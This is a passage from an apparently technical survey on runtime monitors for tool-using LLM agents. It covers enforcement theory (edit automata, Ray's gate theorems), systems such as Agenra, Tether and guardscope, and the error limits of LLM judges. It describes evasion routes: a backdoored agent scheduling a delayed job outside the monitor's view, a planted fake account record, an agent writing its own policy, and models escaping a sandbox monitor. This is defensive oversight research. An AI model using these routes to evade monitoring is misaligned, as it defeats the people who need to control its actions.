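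The method fails if the rule changes slightly. Suppose each payment needs its own confirmation, and the agent always pays the next supplier before confirming the last payment: pay 1, pay 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2, and so on. Every payment is eventually confirmed, but after the first payment at least one is always unconfirmed. The infinite trace is therefore valid, but its only valid opening is the empty one, so the automaton would hold everything back forever. Ligatti and colleagues found the same obstacle with programs that open and close several resources. The firm could avoid it by treating the order of payments to different suppliers as irrelevant and releasing each payment with its own confirmation. That requires a decision about which traces are equivalent, which the theorem for strict equality does not provide.

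### The monitor in the theorem and the monitor people write

The 2003 report illustrates edit automata with the example of a market. A program that takes *n* apples must pay for *n* apples. It may pay first and do other things before taking the apples, but if it takes them first, it must pay at once or the monitor issues a warning. Ligatti and colleagues drew an automaton by hand and stated that it effectively enforces this policy.

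Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, tried to prove this as an exercise, using the general theorem about edit automata. They could not, because the rule was stated only in English and there was no formal test of traces. They wrote one, built the automaton that the theorem's proof prescribes, and compared the two machines.

| Program proposes | English rule suggests | Hand-written automaton | Constructed automaton |
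|---|---|---|---|
| pay 1, take 1 | pay 1, take 1 | take 1, pay 1 | pay 1, take 1 |
| take 1, pay 2, take 2 | pay 2, take 2 | warn | nothing |
| take 1, browse, pay 2, take 2 | warn, browse, pay 2, take 2 | warn, take 2, pay 2 | nothing |

On the compliant run, the two automata output the same actions, except for a difference in order that doesn't matter under the policy. On the other runs their outputs have little in common, and neither automaton does what the policy's English wording seems to mean. The constructed automaton belongs to a narrow class that, at each step, either releases all the actions it has held or adds the current action to the buffer. It can therefore output only what the program proposed, up to the longest valid prefix. The hand-written automaton can issue a warning that the program never proposed, and can continue after a violation.

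The disagreement is possible because soundness and transparency require only that the monitor's output obey the policy when a run violates it. P1, for example, allows payments only to accounts in the supplier register. When the agent proposes to pay the thief, the theorem's automaton suppresses the payment and every later action, because no continuation of that sequence can be valid. Ray's monitor refuses only that call and lets the agent carry on. A third monitor might instead pay the same amount to the paper merchant. This would be absurd, but the monitor would still be sound under P1, and transparent because it changes nothing in compliant runs.

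This matters for backdoors because a payload that a policy forbids always produces a violating run. The firm should therefore specify what the monitor does after a violation as carefully as it specifies the violation. The theorem proves that some automaton enforces the policy, but it doesn't certify a handwritten monitor, which needs its own proof against a formally stated policy. That proof took a paragraph for the two-state automaton that enforces P3. For larger monitors, software can do some of the checking. Riganelli (2017), in *Verifying Policy Enforcers*, writes policies in temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events, so that the verification tool UPPAAL can analyse them. One such policy requires that once a mobile app has created a media player, its screen can stop only after the app has released the player.

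### Agents wait for results

The method fails for an agent at step 3 of the payment example. The agent has asked to open invoice 2, but the request is still in the buffer, so the agent has no invoice to read. The payment has the same problem, because most harnesses run a tool and return its result to the model before asking for the next call. The monitor is waiting for the confirmation before it releases the payment, and the agent is waiting for the payment's result before it writes the confirmation, so neither can proceed.

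The edit automata model avoids this by assuming that actions have no results and that the monitor can always obtain the next action after suppressing one. Even a program that reads a word and prints it back falls outside the theory. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait to see what the program does with the reply and then decide not to send the email, because without the email there is no reply. They add that delaying an action may change its effect, and that a monitor cannot insert an action that needs a secret key it doesn't have.

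Ligatti and colleagues had already recommended the right standard, precise enforcement, in their 2003 report for programs that need an action to return a value before they can continue. Under precise enforcement, an edit automaton can do no more than Schneider's monitor.

A better model has to include the results of actions. *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) requires every action to return a result, even an empty one, and *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results* (Ligatti and Reddy, 2010) builds its *mandatory results automata* on the same idea. Such an automaton sits between the program and the system. It receives the actions that the program wants to take and the results that the system produces, and it responds to each by either sending an action to the system or returning a result to the program. It can therefore run several actions of its own before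 it answers the program, answer without running anything, or change a result before returning it.

The last of these powers is probably the most useful for the bookkeeping agent. Once the agent has opened a client file, P3 blocks harmless emails too. If the agent needs only the client's postal address, the monitor can blank out the rest of the file, and the firm can safely let the agent keep emailing as long as the address isn't secret. A monitor can also remove some triggers this way. In the *BadAgent* experiments, one trigger was hidden in an invisible button on a web page, and a monitor that strips invisible elements from pages would have kept it from the agent. Unlike blocking a forbidden payment, though, this works only if someone has guessed where the trigger might be.

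By returning a result itself, the monitor can also hold an action back without deadlock. It answers the payment call with "queued", the agent writes its confirmation email, and the monitor then sends the payment to the bank. If the bank accepts, the monitor sends the email. If the bank refuses, the monitor drops the email and reports the failure. This works because the agent only needs to know that the payment is queued to take its next step. If it needed the bank's reference number for the email, the monitor would have to invent one, and any later decision based on that number would be wrong. Reading a file or searching a mailbox can't be postponed, because the agent makes those calls to get the result.

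Reddy proves that monitors in this model can enforce all safety policies and some others, including some liveness policies. So some monitors that must return results can still enforce more than Schneider's can, but how much more depends on which results they can supply without falsifying them.

### Events a monitor can only observe

Some events, such as the ticking of a clock, are not a monitor's to block. Basin and colleagues build this limit into the definition of an enforceable policy. Let *O* be the set of actions that the monitor can only observe. A policy *P* then has to meet a stronger condition than ordinary safety:

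$$\sigma \notin P \implies \exists i:\ \sigma[..i] \text{ does not end in } O\ \wedge\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin P$$

Here σ ranges over the traces that can occur. Every violating trace must reach a point where the violation is already unavoidable and the latest action is one the monitor could have stopped. A monitor cannot stop a clock tick, so it cannot prevent a violation that a tick makes unavoidable. Together with requirements about what a computer can decide, this condition is both necessary and sufficient, unlike Schneider's.

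The clock is the standard example of something a monitor cannot control, but for agents, the results of tool calls raise the same difficulty. Suppose the firm forbids the agent from ever receiving a client's bank details. The agent searches its mailbox for "March invoice", and one of the results contains them. The search was permissible when the agent proposed it, since the results might have been harmless. The violation occurs when the result arrives, and a monitor that checks only calls cannot prevent it unless it bans all searches. A monitor that can also edit results can enforce the rule by removing the bank details before the agent receives them.

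Changes by other people belong in the same category. When an employee adds a supplier to the register, the agent's monitor may detect the change without being able to block it. The monitor can still enforce P1 because it controls the payment, but the protection P1 gives then depends on the register being correct.

Basin and colleagues also study whether an algorithm can decide in advance if a policy is enforceable. They show that one can for policies that a finite automaton can express, and that it also produces a monitor when the policy is enforceable. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so the computation may take very long in the worst case. No algorithm can decide enforceability for all policies expressed as context-free languages, a richer class that can describe nested structures such as matching brackets.

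### Deciding before an irreversible action

Ray studies the case closest to a present-day guardrail, a *gate* that receives one proposed call at a time and must immediately allow it, block it or substitute another. A payment or email can't be undone once the gate has allowed it.

Ray's Theorem 1 is about gates that are deterministic register automata. These are state machines that can also store data values and keep counters, such as the running totals for P2. The gate may consult a fixed list of facts about each call, for instance whether a message contains personal data, and the theorem assumes that those answers are always right. For any policy that allows at least one trace, a gate of this kind can be sound and transparent if and only if two conditions hold:

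1. The policy is a safety property.
2. An automaton of the same kind can recognise the policy's *good prefixes*, the finite traces that can still be continued into a valid one.

If both conditions hold, the gate can run the recogniser and refuse calls as the automaton for P3 does.

The other direction is more interesting. Suppose a gate is sound and transparent for a policy that is *not* a safety property. Then there is an infinite trace *x* that breaks the policy although every finite opening of it could still turn out well. For the confirmation rule, *x* might be one payment followed by the opening of invoices forever. Now let the agent propose the actions of *x* one by one:

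- At step *t*, the gate has allowed everything so far and must decide on the action *x*ₜ.
- Some compliant trace *z* begins with the same *t* actions.
- If the agent were following *z*, transparency would oblige the gate to allow *x*ₜ.
- The gate has the same information in both cases, so it allows *x*ₜ here too.

By induction, the gate allows every action of *x*, so the policy is broken. This contradicts soundness, so the policy must be a safety property. The recogniser for the second condition runs the gate on a finite trace and rejects the trace as soon as the gate does anything other than allow an action.

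Letting the gate choose at random doesn't help. To be transparent, the gate must allow each action of *x* with probability one, so it also allows the whole infinite sequence with probability one.

Proposition 1 compares gates with edit automata. Edit automata can enforce everything that gates can, because they can suppress forbidden actions. Gates cannot enforce everything that edit automata can, and Ray's counterexample is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A run with a payment and then a confirmation complies with the rule, so a transparent gate must allow the payment. But the agent may never propose the confirmation. The gate receives the same first call in both cases, and by the time the runs differ, the payment has gone through. An edit automaton can enforce the rule only because it may leave the payment in its buffer.

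Substitution doesn't enlarge the class of policies either. Replacing the payment with a different action alters a run that might have been compliant, while an equivalent payment has the same effect as the original. Substitution can still make a monitor less disruptive. Under P2, if the paper merchant has already received 1,500 euros today and the agent proposes 600 more, the gate could pay 500 instead of refusing the payment. The trace stays within the cap, and compliant runs are unaffected.

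Ray's result is correct for gates, but it depends on two restrictions that a firm can sometimes lift. The first is that the monitor cannot hold calls. A payment becomes irreversible only when the bank receives it, so a tool that collects payments during the day and submits them in the evening restores the monitor's buffer. The second is the strict form of transparency, which rules out insertion. Without it, a monitor could send the confirmation itself immediately after each payment and drop the agent's version if it arrives later. The merchant would get the email slightly earlier, and perhaps in different words. If the firm regards that as equivalent, it has enforced Ray's counterexample even though the payment went out at once.

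A monitor that can insert actions can also enforce some deadlines that a monitor limited to blocking cannot. If the firm must pay every invoice within 30 days, the monitor can pay any that are still unpaid on day 29. But it must then hold bank credentials and read the amounts correctly, which makes it larger and a more attractive target. The added size makes it harder to meet Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to verify completely.

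These powers add little against a hidden rule that steals money. A backdoored agent can confirm its own payment to the thief, and the edit automaton would then release both actions. P1 stops the theft, and blocking is enough to enforce P1. Holding payments back helps when someone other than the agent must confirm them. But if staff must approve each payment before it goes out, the rule is "no payment without prior approval", a safety property that an ordinary gate can enforce.

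## How is an agent's runtime monitor built, and what does it see?

An ordinary gate is enough to enforce the bookkeeping firm's three policies. The firm has to put the gate where every tool call passes through it, supply the facts that the rules refer to, and keep the agent from changing the rules or the facts.

### One payment, from request to result

Suppose the agent paid the paper merchant 840 euros in the morning and opens a second invoice from the same merchant in the afternoon, this time for 600 euros. The model writes a request to pay it. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe a monitor that would handle the call in roughly this order:

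1. The harness finds the request in the model's output and passes it to the monitor instead of the payment tool.
2. The monitor parses the request into a typed event: the tool *pay*, the merchant's account and the amount of 600 euros. It rejects the call if an argument is missing, malformed or unknown to the tool.
3. It looks up what the rules need. The account is in the supplier register, the merchant has received 840 euros today, and the automaton for P3 is in *clear*.
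4. It checks the rules. P1 allows the account, the new total of 1,440 euros is below P2's cap, and P3 doesn't concern payments.
5. It allows the call. It could also have blocked it or replaced it with a smaller payment.
6. It records the new total and only then passes the call to the payment tool.
7. The tool returns its result to the monitor, which updates its records if a rule depends on the result and then hands the result to the model.

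A payment to the thief fails P1 at step 4, so the totals don't change and the model gets a refusal instead of a receipt.

A policy can fail if the monitor and the tool parse the same value differently. For example, "1.200" means 1,200 in German notation but 1.2 in English notation. If the monitor uses the English reading and the bank uses the German one, a payment of 1,200 euros adds only 1.20 to the monitor's running total. The monitor should therefore build the outgoing call from its own parsed values and discard the model's text.

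Agenra deducts each payment from the allowance before the tool runs, and does not restore the amount if the call fails. A bank may carry out a payment but lose the connection before it sends the receipt. If the monitor counted only confirmed payments, the agent could then repeat the call and exceed the cap. As a result of this rule, the monitor occasionally blocks a payment it should allow. If the bank did reject the 600 euros, a second attempt would raise the recorded total to 2,040 euros, and the monitor would block a payment that the firm owes.

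The monitor must also finish recording one call before it checks the next. If two requests for 700 euros arrived together and the monitor compared both with the morning's total of 840, each would appear to bring the total to 1,540, but the merchant would end the day with 2,240 euros. The proofs about Agenra assume that calls come one at a time.

Agenra also protects calls that pass data along by having the agent name a stored value rather than paste in a document. The monitor fetches that value and a record of which tool produced it. If a policy lets only a cleaned summary of a client's file leave the firm, the agent can't submit the raw file and describe it as the summary. Even a word-for-word copy of the summary fails if it comes from another source. The rule covers only the last step, so in a test by Shivakumar and colleagues, an agent could run the cleaning tool on unrelated text written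 by an attacker and send the result. They blocked this by adding a rule about the tool's input.

### What the firm has to trust

All of this depends on facts the monitor gets from elsewhere, including each tool's description. If the payment tool also emails a receipt to any address in its "notes" field and its description omits this, P3 has a gap that no proof about the monitor will reveal.

P2 needs a trusted clock, because an agent that could set the date itself could put every payment on a different day and get a new 2,000-euro allowance each time.

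P1 depends in the same way on the supplier register. In Agenra, a policy can permit an address only if it comes from a specific field in the result of a specific lookup with fixed arguments. The same address from any other tool doesn't count, and if the lookup later returns a different one, the permission lapses for the rest of the task. But if a thief has got into the directory, the lookup returns the thief's address and the monitor permits it, as its rule requires.

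The firm also has to trust the code that passes a call from the monitor to the tool, since the call that runs must be the one the monitor approved. Agenra makes its decisions in a core with proofs checked in Lean, but the Python code that translates policies and starts tools has no such proofs. That code separates the agent from the monitor only with objects inside one Python process. This protects the monitor from an agent that can only propose calls, but not from one that can run arbitrary Python in that process.

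Shivakumar and colleagues do not let the agent change the policy, register values or issue approvals. A sound monitor offers protection only if the policy is fixed beforehand. Otherwise, a model whose trigger is active could write a policy that allows the payload, and the monitor would enforce it.

A firm may still want a model to draft its rules, because writing them by hand is slow. *Tether* notes that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took about five years of work. But a model's drafts need to be checked. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification is the field's bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A sensible arrangement is to have a different model draft the rules before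 the agent starts work and have a person approve them.

### How the rules are written and checked

The simplest rules concern a single action. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives each rule a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In its example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the enforcement is to ask the user. P1 fits this form easily: before a payment, the monitor checks whether the account is in the register and stops the payment if it is not. The check is ordinary code that somebody has to write correctly.

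AgentSpec's hand-written rules stopped over 90 percent of unsafe runs by coding agents and every hazardous action by simulated household robots, while adding only milliseconds of delay. OpenAI's o1 model also wrote rules for the robots. About 96 percent of what those rules flagged was hazardous, but they missed 29 percent of the hazards.

One of AgentSpec's enforcement options is to have the agent's own model reconsider its plan. This may help with ordinary mistakes, but it offers little protection against a backdoor because the same model contains the hidden rule. The firm should instead choose to stop the call or ask a person.

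Many rules concern the order of calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* presents Agent-C, a system whose rules can require, for instance, that a shop's agent identify a customer before opening an order. The rules can also refer to facts outside the trace. One rule allows a refund only to a gift card or the original payment method, so Agent-C looks up that method in the shop's database. Agent-C turns the rules and the trace into a logical formula and gives it to a solver, a program that determines whether a formula can be true.

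Agent-C makes this check while the model is still writing the call. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C goes back and has the model write something else. It can replace a single argument in an open model's call, but it has a closed model write the whole call again because the company behind the model doesn't reveal the full probabilities for each next word.

The tests used τ-bench, a suite of customer-service tasks in retail and air travel. Agents built on open models followed the rules in 38 percent of cases on average with no guardrail, 82 percent with AgentSpec, and 100 percent with Agent-C. Agent-C's design guarantees full compliance if the rules and lookups are right, so its effect on task completion is more informative. With Agent-C, the share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5.

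Blocking can also work much less well. In a different τ-bench study that Dantas and colleagues review, a monitor blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, but the contrast suggests that what a model receives after a refusal may matter as much as the refusal. The result also shows a weakness of rewriting, which gives a model whose trigger is active another attempt. The model may then come up with a harmful call that the rules allow.

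Agenra is designed for permissions that run out as they are used. Suppose the firm gives the agent two permissions, the first for one payment to the printer and the second for one payment to the paper merchant. The agent can pay them in either order. A manager then widens the first permission to cover either supplier, which looks harmless. But Agenra uses the first permission that fits, so if the agent pays the merchant first, it can no longer pay the printer. It can also now pay the merchant twice, which the firm never intended.

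Better bookkeeping can't always fix this. If one permission covers A or B and another covers A or C, a monitor that receives a request for A must use up one of them, and the next request may need the one it used. Agenra instead checks each policy revision before it takes effect, by trying to prove that every sequence of calls that succeeded under the old permissions still succeeds under the new ones. On 51 revisions that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote for the test, it approved all 21 that preserved existing work and none of the 30 that didn't. Approval doesn't mean a revision is safe, since letting an agent send two emails instead of one also preserves all existing work.

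P1 needs a register that somebody maintains. A firm without one could judge payees by the agent's history instead. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tests such rules in metric first-order temporal logic, a temporal logic that also covers elapsed time and data. A rule that the agent may pay only accounts it has met before reads

$$\square\ \forall p\ \big(\text{transfer}(p) \implies \blacklozenge\ \text{known}(p)\big)$$

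where □ means "at every point in the trace", ◆ means "at some earlier point", and known(*p*) means that account *p* appeared as a sender or recipient in the firm's account data.

The study ran MonPoly, an existing monitoring program, on recordings of agents at work, so it measured what the rules would have flagged without blocking anything. In the AgentDojo recordings, the agents read emails and documents containing planted malicious instructions. The STAC recordings contain 483 chains of calls that look harmless individually but end in harm. Five general rules, such as "no transfer without an earlier approval", flagged 70.1 percent of the successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8 percent of the STAC chains. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, far too many for a monitor that blocks actions.

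Most of these problems come from gaps in the recordings. An AgentDojo user gives one instruction at the start and never speaks again, so the user cannot approve a transfer later and the rule flags every one. By contrast, in 52.5 percent of τ-bench recordings the user gives permission before the agent changes anything. None of the three attack collections in the study records the time of a call, so they cannot be used to test a daily cap like P2.

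The rule about known accounts did better than the general rule about transfers. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it reduced false alarms from 44 to 24 percent of harmless runs, though detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2 to 70.0 percent. The false alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless runs from many models, switching to the known-accounts rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

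But an attacker can exploit the history. One planted line that looked like an account record made 94 percent of the 403 flagged banking runs pass. A stricter rule counts an account as known only if it appeared in the result of a lookup the agent issued. This rule stopped the attack completely and changed no other result, so testing without an attacker would not have revealed the original rule's weakness. A backdoored agent can issue its own lookups, so the firm must also limit which tools count as records, excluding ones like mailbox search that return whatever strangers have sent.

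The last of the five systems, *Tether*, checks what commands do to files and networks.

| System | What its rules can refer to | When it checks | Source of the attacks in its tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, by Wang and colleagues | the next action and coded conditions | before the action | requests for risky code, hazardous household tasks |
| Agent-C, in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* | earlier calls, their results, a tool's database | while the model writes the call | users who tried to get round a shop's rules |
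| Agenra, by Shivakumar and colleagues | permissions already used, origin of each argument | before the tool runs | forbidden sends in prepared workflows |
| MonPoly, in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* | earlier events, their data and timing | afterwards, on recordings | planted instructions, chains of harmless-looking calls |
| *Tether* | sensitivity of files, network destinations | after a trial run, before the effects become permanent | agents with a harmful side task |

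None of these attacks came from a backdoor in the weights. The proofs still apply to backdoors, but the detection rates don't, because they measure how often certain known attacks broke certain rules, and whoever plants a backdoor can pick a payload that breaks none of those rules. *Tether*'s tests are the most similar to the backdoor case because the agent itself set out to do harm.

### Can a rule ever fire?

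Suppose an employee writes the automaton for P3 but leaves out the transition from *clear* to *exposed*. The monitor will never block an email, and ordinary use won't reveal the mistake, because users have no reason to complain about a rule that never blocks anything. The firm would like a program that checks whether a set of rules could ever block a call, given any sequence of calls.

Ray's Theorem 6, an impossibility result for policies with two adjustable counters, rules out a general program of this kind. The proof turns a two-counter Minsky machine, a simple computer that runs a list of instructions, into a policy. An instruction either adds one to a counter or tests whether a counter is zero and, if it isn't, subtracts one. Each of these also specifies the next instruction, and a separate instruction halts the machine.

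Ray's policy has two counters and one state for each of the machine's instructions. Whenever the agent makes a call named *tick*, the policy carries out one instruction. The state for "halt" is forbidden, so the policy blocks some sequence of calls if and only if the machine halts. A program that could always determine whether a policy ever blocks anything would therefore solve the halting problem for these machines, which is also unsolvable.

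A monitor can still enforce this policy, since it only has to carry out one instruction per call. Business rules can contain such counters, for example to track unused approvals or advances that a supplier has yet to work off. A particular set of these rules may be easy to analyse, but no method can analyse every such set.

Theorem 7 gives the general method for the restricted language whose counters only go up. Each test in that language compares one counter, with or without the proposed amount, to a fixed number. Two simplifications then make the possible runs searchable:

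- Once the merchant's total has passed 2,000 euros, it can never come back down, so all higher totals are equivalent. In whole euros, the search needs only the values from 0 to 2,001.
- One supplier's payments don't affect another's total. If any sequence of calls breaks the cap, then a sequence with a single supplier does too, so the search can ignore the rest of the register.

The number of combinations can still be enormous, because a cap of a billion takes only ten digits to write. But the search can follow one path at a time without storing the others, so the memory it needs grows only polynomially with the length of the rules. The problem is therefore in PSPACE.

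P2 fits the language because each supplier has a separate counter for each day, so no counter has to be reset. The language has to ban comparisons between counters because a rule could otherwise count additions in one counter and subtractions in another, then test for zero by checking whether the two were equal. That would bring back the problem of Theorem 6.

For richer rules, a firm can look for a proof in each case but may not find one. For the 24 rules in *Tether*'s experiments, a language model wrote proofs of seven broader guarantees, including that secret data never enters the agent's context. Lean, which rejects incorrect proofs, checked them.

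### From typed tools to a shell

The firm's rules are exact because the agent acts through tools whose functions are known, such as an email tool or a payment tool with a field for the amount. But a coding agent usually works through a shell, where one line of text can start any program on the machine. The text of a command may not reveal its effect, as with the two identical uploads in *Tether*'s example of the overwritten report.

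*Tether* finds out what a command does by running it on a disposable copy of the file system. It records the command's system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) and holds its network traffic at a proxy. The first upload opens the report, reads it and connects to an outside server, which *Tether* summarises as "upload report to server". The copy command reads the inventory and writes the report, so *Tether* relabels the report before the second upload. If the policy allows everything a command did, *Tether* makes the file changes permanent. Otherwise, it discards the copy.

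A command can read its own file changes in the copy before anyone has approved them, so the agent's need for results is much less of a problem for files. But a program may need a server's reply to a network request before it can continue, so the proxy must decide on each request from what has happened so far.

System calls don't show whether data moved from one file to another, so *Tether*'s cautious assumption turns the rule "upload no sensitive data" into "upload nothing that might contain sensitive data". If the bookkeeping agent worked through a shell and searched the whole disk for an invoice number, the search would open every client file. The automaton for P3 would then move to *exposed*, and the agent couldn't send outside email for the rest of the run. With typed tools, the same search would return one invoice.

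Such searches caused 17 of *Tether*'s 74 false alarms. Another 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files, and 7 from connections to undeclared servers. The rules arguably worked as intended in those 57 cases. However, the team had refined the rules on recordings from the same benchmarks, so unfamiliar tasks could well produce more false alarms.

*Tether* becomes unsound if it misses a way to move data, whereas overestimating where data has gone only makes it less convenient. Linux has many ways to move data, and the Lean proofs don't cover *Tether*'s translation of system calls into actions like "copy" and "upload". To test the translation, the team generated random chains of file operations and compared the result with the known flow of data. They also had an agent attack the system. Early versions missed hard links, for example, which give one file two names. The agent's success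 rate fell from 40 percent to zero over three rounds of repairs, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that no gaps remain.

The translation misses some activity. *Tether* stops tracing a command when its foreground part ends, and it doesn't follow data into databases. It can forbid background processes and database connections, but many programming tasks need them. It can read encrypted web traffic only when that traffic goes to servers that the team simulated for the tests. *Tether* reports that 28 percent of the runs in one benchmark and 22 percent in the other could be judged only by their content, as when an agent inserts a malicious change into a file it is allowed to edit.

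A bookkeeping agent doesn't need a shell, so the firm can leave it out and have exact rules without hindering the agent's work.

### Is every action checked?

A monitor can apply its rules only to actions that reach it. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight designs that differ in where the monitor sits, including one with no monitor. They worked out which paths each design should check. They then ran the same 15 prepared actions under each design, without a language model, and compared the monitor's log with a separate record from a sensor in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

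The most common products are gateways, which sit between the harness and tools on other servers. In the tests, a plain gateway checked only calls to those tools, so it missed calls to tools running on the same machine. A gateway combined with checks inside the harness controlled all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included starting programs, writing files, reading credentials and opening network connections, took effect unchecked.

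Five of the 15 paths escape every design outside the kernel:

- code inside the harness works on files or the network directly;
- the agent uses a helper program on the same machine, which passes the request on;
- the agent hands a job to a scheduler, which runs it later;
- a child process keeps running after the call that started it has ended;
- a tool server sends a request back to the harness.

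A backdoored agent with shell access could use a delayed job to avoid the monitor. For example, it could schedule a script for 3 a.m., and the monitor would check the scheduling command but not what the script does when it runs.

In principle, a monitor in the kernel can check 13 of the 15 paths. ActPlane, the kernel monitor that Toyoda and colleagues tested, checked only seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and stopping one. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message of a type it doesn't cover. The harness and gateway have almost exactly the opposite gaps, so the two kinds of monitor together should have checked 14 of the 15 actions, though nobody ran that combination.

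They would not have checked them equally well. A kernel monitor can detect that a process opened a file and connected to an address, but it can't detect the payee or amount of a payment. It could restrict the agent's network traffic but not enforce P2.

The 15 actions tested only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the other 11 come from reasoning about the designs. "Checked" means only that a monitor had the chance to decide, however good or bad its rules were.

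Blocking a path is often easier than checking it. When Toyoda and colleagues blocked all network traffic that didn't go through the gateway, the two direct connections failed, and the kernel sensor confirmed the failures. The firm can block the bookkeeping agent's outside connections in the same way, run the agent under an account that can't schedule jobs, and keep the bank credentials in the payment tool, where the agent can't read them.

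Any useful agent can still cause harm through the text it shows its user. Suppose that, without calling a tool, the agent reports that the paper merchant has changed banks and gives a new account number, and an employee then makes the transfer by hand. A monitor can treat the reply as an action, as Shivakumar and colleagues do for replies that need protection, and compare any account number in it with the register. If the agent instead persuades the employee to add the new account to the register, the monitor has to interpret the message.

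## What is lost when a fallible model judges the actions?

P3 blocks every outside email once the agent has opened a client file, including the harmless confirmation to the paper merchant. The firm would rather forbid only the emails that give something away. Suppose it replaces P3 with a narrower policy:

- **P4:** send no client's personal data to an address outside the approved list.

The monitor can check the address with a lookup, but it can't determine that way whether an email contains personal data. A pattern search will find account numbers but miss "the baker next to the station is two months behind on her rent", which identifies a client without a name or a number. For P4 the monitor therefore needs a *judge*, a classifier or language model that decides a question of meaning. Ray's Theorem 1, the exact result about gates, assumes that such answers are always right. Real judges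 make mistakes, so the firm has to choose how many violations to let through and how many harmless emails to block.

### Misses and false blocks

A judge in Ray's theory gives each proposed call a score *s*, higher for more suspicious calls, and the monitor blocks the call if *s* reaches a threshold θ. In most of the experiments the judge was an ordinary language model with a one-paragraph prompt asking how likely the action was, from 0 to 100, to violate a safety, privacy or financial policy. Such a monitor has two error rates:

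$$\text{miss rate } \beta = \Pr(s < \theta \mid \text{violation}), \qquad \text{false-block rate } \alpha = \Pr(s \ge \theta \mid \text{compliant})$$

Lowering the threshold reduces misses and adds false blocks. Ray illustrates this with an artificial judge whose scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for compliant calls and on 2.5 for violations. The two curves give these operating points:

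| Miss rate | Threshold | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.22 | 11% |
| 5% | 0.86 | 20% |
| 2% | 0.45 | 33% |
| 0.1% | −0.59 | 72% |

This judge is good by the usual measure, the AUC. Given one violation and one compliant call, it scores the violation higher 96 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a judge that guesses. But if the firm wants to miss only one violation in a thousand, the monitor has to block almost three quarters of the harmless calls.

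### The best trade that the information allows

A cleverer rule than a threshold might seem to offer a way out. Ray's Theorem 2 sets the limit. Let *I* stand for everything the judge receives about a call, such as the text of the email and the earlier actions. Let *P*₁ be the distribution of *I* among violations and *P*₀ its distribution among compliant calls. The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is

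$$L(I) = \frac{P_1(I)}{P_0(I)}$$

The best rule blocks the observations with the highest ratios, and blocks those exactly at the cutoff with a fixed probability, as Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933. Blocking an observation *i* catches a share *P*₁(*i*) of the violations but also blocks a share *P*₀(*i*) of the compliant calls. To catch a given share of violations while blocking as few compliant calls as possible, the monitor should start with the observations that have the most violations per compliant call. Any other rule can be improved by replacing a low-ratio observation with a high-ratio one.

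For each miss rate, the information available to a monitor determines the lowest false-block rate it can achieve, and plotting these minimums gives a curve. A larger model, a better prompt or a vote among several judges may bring the firm's monitor closer to the curve, but cannot beat it using the same information. To miss no violations, the monitor must block every observation that a violation could produce. If some violating email looks identical to a compliant one, the monitor must then block the compliant one too, so a monitor for P4 cannot be both sound (missing no violations) and transparent (blocking no compliant actions).

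More information can improve the curve and never worsens it for the best possible rule, but a real judge may not use that information well. Ray built 123 pairs of tool calls in which the call and all the surrounding text were identical, but the instruction came from the user in one case and from the untrusted output of a tool in the other. A judge that received only the call could not tell them apart. Ray's judges also received the source. With ties counted as half, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call the higher score in 96.7 percent of pairs, one with 3 billion in 56.1 percent, and one with half a billion in 50 percent, which is no better than guessing.

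The experiment tested planted instructions, but a backdoor's payload is also something the user didn't request. Seeing the user's request therefore gives a judge a clue that the action alone doesn't, if the judge is capable enough to use it.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, prove a related limit that needs only one number. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of observations. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The bound is

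$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \le \text{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

where TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of violations the monitor flags, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of compliant calls it flags. For the proof, let φ(*o*) be the probability that the monitor flags observation *o*. Then

$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = \sum_o \varphi(o)\,\big(P_1(o) - P_0(o)\big)$$

This sum is largest when the monitor flags exactly those observations that are more common among violations than among harmless calls, and it then equals the total variation distance (TV). The true-positive rate is one minus the miss rate, so the miss rate and the false-block rate must add up to at least 1 − TV. If the distance is 0.1, a monitor that blocks 5 percent of harmless calls catches at most 15 percent of violations. For the artificial judge the distance is 0.79, so its two error rates add up to at least 21 percent.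 It therefore cannot meet Ray's example target for a real deployment, a miss rate of 5 percent with 10 percent false blocks, because those rates add up to only 15 percent.

Hu and Wang show that checking steps individually fails when each step looks like ordinary traffic and the harm exists only in the combination. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models told to escape a simulated sandbox evaded a monitor that was shown only their actions more often than earlier models did.

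### From one email to a whole run

A miss rate for single calls can look reassuring until the calls add up. If a run contains *H* violating calls and the monitor misses each with probability β, independently of the others, the chance that at least one goes through is

$$1 - (1 - \beta)^H$$

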